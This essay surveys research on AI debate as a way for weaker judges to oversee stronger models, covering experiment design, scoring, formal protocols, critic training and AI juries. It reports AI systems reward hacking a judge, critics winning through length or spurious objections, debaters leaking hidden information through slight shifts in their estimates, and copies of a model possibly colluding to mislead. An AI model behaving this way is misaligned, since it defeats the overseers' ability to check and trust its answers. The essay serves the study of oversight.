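Judges differ a lot in accuracy. The best two in New York were right in all 36 debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90 per cent of the time. This suggests that there is something to learn, but it doesn't prove that training works, since the best judges may have had talent or luck.

The obvious way to start is with a few practice debates with immediate feedback. Liu and colleagues gave their judges one practice debate. They also made people read each speech before voting, and excluded 31 of 400 for failing a question about the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Such precautions matter with judges recruited online. Barnes and colleagues moved away from crowd workers partly because they hurried. Researchers should set exclusion rules before they see any verdicts, and apply them equally to debates and consultancies.

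Before giving a verdict, the judge should write down the strongest argument for each answer and why one outweighs the other. The experiment with Chinese judges supports this, though a compulsory wait might work equally well. Judges in consultancies need to do the same, or the experiment will partly measure the effect of writing.

### Scoring the judge

Asking only which answer is right wastes information, because a judge who is 51 per cent sure counts the same as one who is 99 per cent sure. Michael and colleagues asked for probabilities and scored judges with the formula

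score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the true answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Scores are never above zero, and higher is better.

Suppose a judge continues three times and finishes 90 per cent sure that the door was open. The extra rounds take 0.15 off the score. If the door was open, the score is log₂(0.9) − 0.15 ≈ −0.30. If the cargo had shifted instead, the judge gave the true answer only a 10 per cent chance, so the score is log₂(0.1) − 0.15 ≈ −3.47.

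Because confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty, judges score best when they report how sure they really are. The table shows what happens if a judge who is 90 per cent sure reports a different figure.

| Reported probability | Score if right | Score if wrong | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.66 | −1.89 | −0.79 |
| 90% | −0.30 | −3.47 | −0.62 |
| 99% | −0.16 | −6.79 | −0.83 |

The same holds for any belief. If the judge's real probability is q and the reported one is r, the expected score is

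q log₂(r) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − r) − 0.05t.

The last term doesn't depend on r. Setting the derivative of the rest to zero gives q/r = (1 − q)/(1 − r), which is true only when r = q.

The penalty for continuing is small enough that a judge who is 90 per cent sure should ask for another round if they expect it to leave them justifiably 92 per cent sure. New York's judges still stopped too early. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round also put them off. Compulsory rounds should carry no penalty, since the judge didn't choose them.

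A judge who reports 100 per cent confidence in a wrong answer scores minus infinity, so the form should accept nothing above 99 per cent. Researchers should also pay judges according to their average score. In New York everyone earned an hourly wage, and the only incentive to score well was a leaderboard. A judge far behind on a leaderboard can reach the top only by taking risks, so they may exaggerate their confidence.

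A judge who reports 50 per cent at the start and stops scores −1. The New York judges averaged −0.89 after debates between people but −1.24 after consultancies. They were right in 74 per cent of consultancies, but their overconfidence and the penalty for extra rounds left them with a worse score than if they had reported 50 per cent at the start and stopped.

### Asking the debaters what they believe

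Debaters should privately record three estimates of the probability that each answer is right: one after reading the report but before learning their side, one after preparing, and one after the debate. Judges and other debaters must never see these estimates. A small payment for accuracy would give debaters a reason to answer honestly.

Suppose debaters start, on average, 85 per cent sure that the door was open. After preparation, those defending the door average 90 per cent and those defending the cargo average 75. Because the debaters were assigned their sides at random, the 15-point gap is role-induced bias. A researcher who asked only at the end might conclude that the second group had understood the report less well.

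The estimates also show whether the experiment is testing deliberate deception. A debater who has convinced herself that the cargo shifted is making an honest mistake, and may sound different from one who knows she is deceiving the judge. If most debaters on the dishonest side believe their case by the time they speak, the results provide little evidence about lying.

Answering the first question might reduce the bias, because people like to be consistent. Researchers could skip it for a random half of the debaters and compare the two halves later. When teams argue the same question twice, only the estimates from the first debate measure the bias cleanly, because by the second debate everyone has already defended the other answer.

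### How many sessions?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a true difference as large as the one in New York, 84 per cent against 74. They accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. The standard formula for the number of independent judgements in each group is

n = 7.85 × [0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26] ÷ (0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 256.

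The constant 7.85 comes from the two error rates, and the terms in square brackets measure how much individual verdicts vary. An experiment the size of New York's, with 154 debates and 96 consultancies, would detect a true ten-point difference slightly less than half the time.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* based its minimum of 200 participants on a medium-sized effect. Its debate and consultancy judges differed by about nine points. Reliably detecting a gap of that size would take about 500 judges in each group, more than five times as many as the study had.

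These figures assume that every verdict is independent, which is true only if each judge decides one case and no two cases share a story. Ten verdicts from one careful judge tell researchers less than ten verdicts from ten people. If each judge decides m cases and a share ρ of the variation in verdicts comes from differences between judges, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

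With ten cases per judge and ρ = 0.05, the factor is 1.45, and each group needs about 370 sessions. Having the same judges decide both debates and consultancies, in random order, would recover some of the loss, because a judge's general ability would then affect both groups. Asking several questions about one ferry report, or holding two debates on one question, raises the same problem. Michael and colleagues found little sign that the choice of story or question determined the result, but they had only two or three debates on a typical story and could have missed such an effect.

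Three groups of 370 sessions make about 1,100 in total. The New York team collected 413, including those with GPT-4, between February and August, and took almost a year to get from the first pilots to the final results. A new team could save money by giving the untrained group fewer sessions and accepting a less precise answer about training. It should set the number of sessions in advance and publish the plan, as Liu and colleagues did, so that it isn't tempted to stop collecting data once the result looks good.

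### How the experiment can fail

| What goes wrong | How it shows | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters defend the wrong answer weakly | Judges do as well with dishonest consultants as with honest ones | Pay debaters for winning, and keep the ones who win most often |
| Something besides the argument reveals the liar | Readers can pick out the honest side after researchers black out every quotation and factual claim | Written speeches, released together |
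| Teammates go easy on one another | Wrong answers do better when the debaters are strangers | Recruit from several clubs, and mix them |
| Judges learn the question set | Their estimates before the debate become more accurate over time | New documents, and more than one way of choosing wrong answers |

A weak defence of the wrong answer is the most serious failure, because it makes debate look better than it is. The New York sessions with GPT-4 showed a sign of this failure. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when the consultant was dishonest and 74 per cent when it was honest, so its lies were evidently easy to spot.

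Even skilled debaters may miss the strongest argument for a wrong answer, and the transcripts won't show what they missed. After the main experiment, researchers could offer outsiders a prize for better defences of the wrong answers that lost, let the honest side reply, and show the new debates to fresh judges. If many of those wrong answers now win, the accuracy measured in the main experiment was too high.

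Friendly norms among the debaters may have affected New York's results. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the experiment, the researchers hired half of the university's debate team. The software hid people's names, but the debaters wrote informally (one speech begins "Judge are u serious?"), and teammates may have recognised each other's style. A student who will see the judge at practice the next day may hesitate to tell an outrageous lie. Michael and colleagues asked participants after each session to guess who else had taken part. A new experiment should do the same and check whether the guesses are more accurate than chance.

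Judges can learn patterns in the question set even if they never see the same story twice. If researchers always choose the most tempting wrong answer, an experienced judge may learn to favor the answer that sounds less natural. That would raise accuracy in both debates and consultancies, and might hide a difference between them.

### When people are still worth using

AI debaters are cheaper than people and never tire, so the main reason now to use human stand-ins is that models trained to be truthful may argue the dishonest side badly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required each debater to keep to a consistent line of argument, because otherwise the two might have drifted towards the same position in different words. A student who wants to win doesn't need that rule. Newer models may lie much better when told to, but researchers can't know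 that without something to compare them with.

Researchers could compare human and AI liars by having the same AI system defend the true answer against a person in some debates and against another AI system in others, without telling judges which is which. If people fool the judges more often, experiments with only AI debaters underestimate what a determined liar could do. If the AI opponent fools them more often, there is little reason to keep paying students to argue for false answers.

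Experiments with human stand-ins can also compare debate rules. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that if one form of debate is more accurate than another with human debaters, it may also be more accurate with advanced AI, even if the accuracy figures differ. If compulsory extra rounds reduce mistakes when students argue, they will probably help when AI systems argue, because the judge is human in both cases.

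People are a poor choice for testing dozens of small changes in wording, where each comparison needs hundreds of debates. They also can't stand in for a system that knows more than any person or can write a thousand-step argument in seconds. To find out whether a particular AI system misleads its supervisors, researchers have to test that system.

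## Which practices carry over when AI systems do the arguing?

AI debaters can be copies of the same model, which gives both sides equally skilled advocates, something no court can do with lawyers. But equal skill doesn't guarantee a fair contest if the two roles differ. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a single model both to solve maths problems and to criticise the solutions before an AI judge. In early runs the critic's comments grew much longer, and it soon won almost every time because the judge favoured length. Limiting each criticism to 150 words restored the balance, but it may not leave the critic enough room to explain a subtle error.

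Copies also have the same blind spots, so both may miss an error that a different model would detect. Pairing different models could help, but then one side may argue better than the other.

Software can check AI debaters' quotations as it checked the New York students', and some disputes narrow to a fact that anyone can look up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a computer program. A second system says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the calculation, and the second disputes one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

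### Stopping at the disputed step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a formal protocol in 2023 that treats silence as concession, like the burden of rejoinder in policy debate, but gives the opponent a better chance to object. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the protocol step by step.

The protocol suits questions that could be settled by a long written procedure in which people answer many small questions. Suppose the question is whether a company's annual report is misleading, and people are asked about hundreds of its passages. One AI debater, Alice, says the procedure would find the report misleading, and the other, Bob, disputes this.

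1. Alice estimates how likely a person is to answer yes to the next small question. For example, she says there is a 70 per cent chance that a reader would take a certain chart to mean that costs fell.
2. A random draw settles the answer, with a 70 per cent chance of yes. Both debaters contribute to the draw, so neither can control it.
3. Bob either accepts the estimate or stops the debate.
4. If he stops it, the judge collects people's answers to that one question. Alice loses if her estimate was too far off, and otherwise Bob loses.
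5. If he never stops it, the answer at the last step becomes the verdict.

Bob's silence is better evidence here than a debater's silence in a tournament, because Bob doesn't have to answer a dozen arguments in eight minutes. He needs to find only one bad estimate, and the judge checks only that estimate. In a courtroom cross-examination, by contrast, the judge has to decide what the whole exchange shows.

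The protocol works only if Bob can tell when an estimate is wrong. Alice also has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge, which in the programming example would mean documenting every piece of the code. Finally, small errors must not add up to a wrong verdict, and a number K measures how much they can change the final answer. Even when K is 1, an estimate has to be within 1/600 of the truth, or a sixth of a percentage point, and the formula requires millions of human answers to check it. Nobody could collect that many to settle one step, so a practical version would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

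Holland and colleagues add that a debate can do harm even when the verdict is correct. Alice can change her estimates slightly without reducing her chance of winning, and use those changes to pass the judge information unrelated to the question. Each step reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. For instance, an AI system might correctly defend a bridge design but take all its examples from one steelmaker, leaving the supervisor with a good opinion of that firm.

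This result is about information in a mathematical model, so it doesn't show how far people's opinions would shift. Nor is it an argument that honest debaters lose, despite the paper's title. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose checking whether a debater's estimates lean the same way over many steps, which gives the judge more work.

### When neither side can find the error

If Bob knows that an argument contains an error but can't locate it, his silence is little evidence that the argument is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to handle these obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice must then choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither debater can find a flaw,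 Bob wins.

The RSA-2048 example shows how this helps. When a dishonest Alice says that neither range contains a prime factor, Bob can't tell which claim is false, so he gives each a 50 per cent probability. Alice can't factor the number either, so she doesn't know which of his estimates is too low. If each claim is only 50 per cent likely, she is far from showing that both are true.

The burden of proof is therefore on Alice, and some correct arguments will fail. If an honest argument has 100 independent steps and Bob can reasonably be only 99 per cent sure of each, the chance that all of them hold is about 37 per cent. Alice needs an argument that can tolerate some doubt, such as a set of software tests that together support her claim even if a few are unreliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't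 have a large effect on the probability of the main one. An honest Alice can lose without a stable argument, but Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice on average, using about as much computation as she does.

The first version of the proof defined stability incorrectly. Three of the paper's co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose simpler rules for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or dispute one of her smaller claims. In their example, Alice says that most published papers on a topic support a statistical assumption. Suppose there are 99 papers and she says 66 support it. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims about individual papers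 are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one at random, and ten independent tries would catch her about 94 per cent of the time. But if she says only 50 papers support the assumption, a single mistake could reverse the result, so Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive.

Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other debater does. The guarantee requires many debates when claims rest on other claims. With five levels like the one above, each debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false claim, so it could take about 3,000 debates to be 95 per cent sure of catching Alice. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims at the bottom level, but the judge still has to settle one small claim per debate. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it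 can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

These guarantees assume that the judge answers the small questions correctly. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving suggests letting Bob overwrite the judge's answers to a small share of questions. Ideal debaters would then win only with arguments that still hold when that many answers are wrong. This would protect against rare errors, but not against a prejudice that affects half of the judge's answers.

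### Training against a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate prevents reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems, with a smaller model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge voted eight times on whether a solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

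When the model trained without a critic, the judge approved more and more of its solutions while their accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the model kept most of what it had learned. Its highest accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained with the answer key. The stability matters more than the two-point gain because, without an answer key, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so doesn't know when to stop training.

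A still weaker judge was easier to fool, but an extra round in which the solver answered the critic made up for this. But the result may depend on careful tuning. Kenton and colleagues think a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something like the word limit prevents it. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

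*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested the judge's verdicts without training the debaters. One model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline, open consultancy, had no critic. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge that approved everything would score badly. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

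In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once the critic had spoken, treating its opinion as evidence to summarise. A critic that knows no more than the judge has little to add, and if the judge simply trusts the critic, the result still depends on one model's unchecked word. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on debate, a developer could measure how much better the critic is than the judge and how much the judge checks.

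Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in this experiment, although an extra round helped Kenton and colleagues' weaker judge. The two results may be compatible. A single criticism may contain most of the useful information when nobody is training the critic. But a critic that is being trained can learn to make bad objections, and the solver then needs a chance to answer them.

### AI judges and juries

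Debate doesn't reliably make AI judges more accurate, though they are cheap enough to use throughout training. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the science and technology debates raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, which could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so the debates could do little to improve their accuracy and could reduce it.

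Earlier work fits this explanation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a story that the judge couldn't. Debate helped AI judges, and human judges did even better. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested questions where the debaters had no extra text to read, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). On those questions, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

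The judge's ability may matter more than the debaters'. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared models of different general ability in four oversight games. In their main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The researchers estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time against a system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system used in chess. The success rate in the other games, such as finding hidden flaws in code, was below 14 per cent. Debate's success rate also fell further as the stronger system improved.

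Courts and tournaments use panels partly because several judges can correct one another's mistakes, but AI judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. These were not debates, but the same problem would affect a debate jury. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about as much as this number of independent votes:

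k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the figure above about 2.6. The panel agreed with the majority of 100 human annotators 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. On two similar tasks, the best model beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

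Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that a small model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with the majority of five votes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested every three-member jury drawn from five leading small models, and the best jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

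Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata made a theoretical case in 2026 for juries whose members differ. A dishonest debater can win by exploiting a systematic error in the judge, and adding judges who make different errors might prevent this, while adding judges who share the error won't. "Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate" gives this some support. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, which could be chance. With a mixture of models, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The members of the mixed panels also had different personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity helped. Kohli's results suggest that using models from different companies is not enough, and that developers should measure how often the judges make the same mistakes.

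AI judges should also vote before they discuss a case. When three copies of one model had to agree, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), seven AI judges voted separately on whether computer code was correct. The majority was right 65.3 per cent of the time in the closest votes and 85.5 per cent of the time in the rest, so a close vote was a useful sign that the verdict needed checking. That disagreement disappeared after the judges read one another's reasons just once.

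### Should sides be assigned?

Assigning sides guarantees a disagreement, which is useful in an experiment even if the model would normally give the right answer. But in everyday supervision, it is wasteful to make a model defend an answer it would otherwise mark as wrong, and rewarding it for winning may teach it to deceive.

In the original proposal, debaters choose their own answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) suggests judging a debate design by whether the most persuasive answer is accurate. This is a good test when debaters can choose, because training will push them towards whatever answer wins. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) measures how much more a format rewards truth-telling than deception. An experiment with assigned sides can help estimate that difference, even if the final system lets debaters choose.

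A critic's rewards can effectively assign it a side even when its instructions don't. Kenton and colleagues didn't assign sides, and one version of their instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. But the critic earned more whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one. If developers want a critic to admit that an answer is right, they have to reward it for doing so. "Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models" allows this, because the critic can agree with the solver and both can win.

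*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* goes further and lets both sides change their answers. Two AI experts begin with different answers to a difficult question. In each round, they look for the crux, the premise or step that explains their disagreement, and each keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker judge then reads the discussion. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 49.2 per cent when the experts had to keep defending their original answers.

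This is evidence that debaters should be free to concede, but not that random assignment is harmful, because the experts in both versions began with answers they had chosen. The experiment used only cases in which at least one expert started with the right answer, so it doesn't cover two copies of a model that make the same mistake and have no disagreement to resolve. The researchers also assume that the experts are broadly honest. A dishonest expert could pretend to be persuaded, or talk an honest one into a false consensus that the judge would probably accept.

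A supervisor could combine these approaches by letting systems choose their answers and concede in routine work. In a random sample of cases, the supervisor would assign an opponent to attack the answer the systems agreed on. If the attacks often expose errors, the supervisor will know that agreement between the systems isn't enough to show that an answer is right.

### Penalties without a career

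A lawyer who lies to a court risks disbarment or a perjury charge, and may lose the trust of judges for years. These penalties have no ready equivalent for AI systems. A copy of a model that loses one debate has no licence to revoke and no later cases in which judges might distrust it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that social norms and institutions don't constrain AI systems as they do people.

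Developers can penalise lies during training. Suppose a lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and the judge detects one lie in twenty. The penalty for a detected lie must be worth more than two wins (0.10 ÷ 0.05) to outweigh the expected gain from lying. But this penalty also favours lies that are hard to detect, so developers need to improve checking as well. It also doesn't deter a system that is no longer in training.

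As a partial substitute for reputation, a company could record how often each model's factual claims turn out to be false over thousands of debates. This record would be more thorough than a judge's memory of a lawyer, but it would be less useful after an update because the new version might behave differently.

The shared culture of debaters and lawyers is harder to replace. The New York students developed a norm against obvious lying through months of judging one another and discussing mistakes. Training could teach AI debaters similar rules, but people can't assume the debaters will follow those rules when breaking them would help them win. Copies of one model might cooperate to mislead the judge, as Engels and colleagues warn. Opposing lawyers can collude too, but they have different clients and each would be risking their career.
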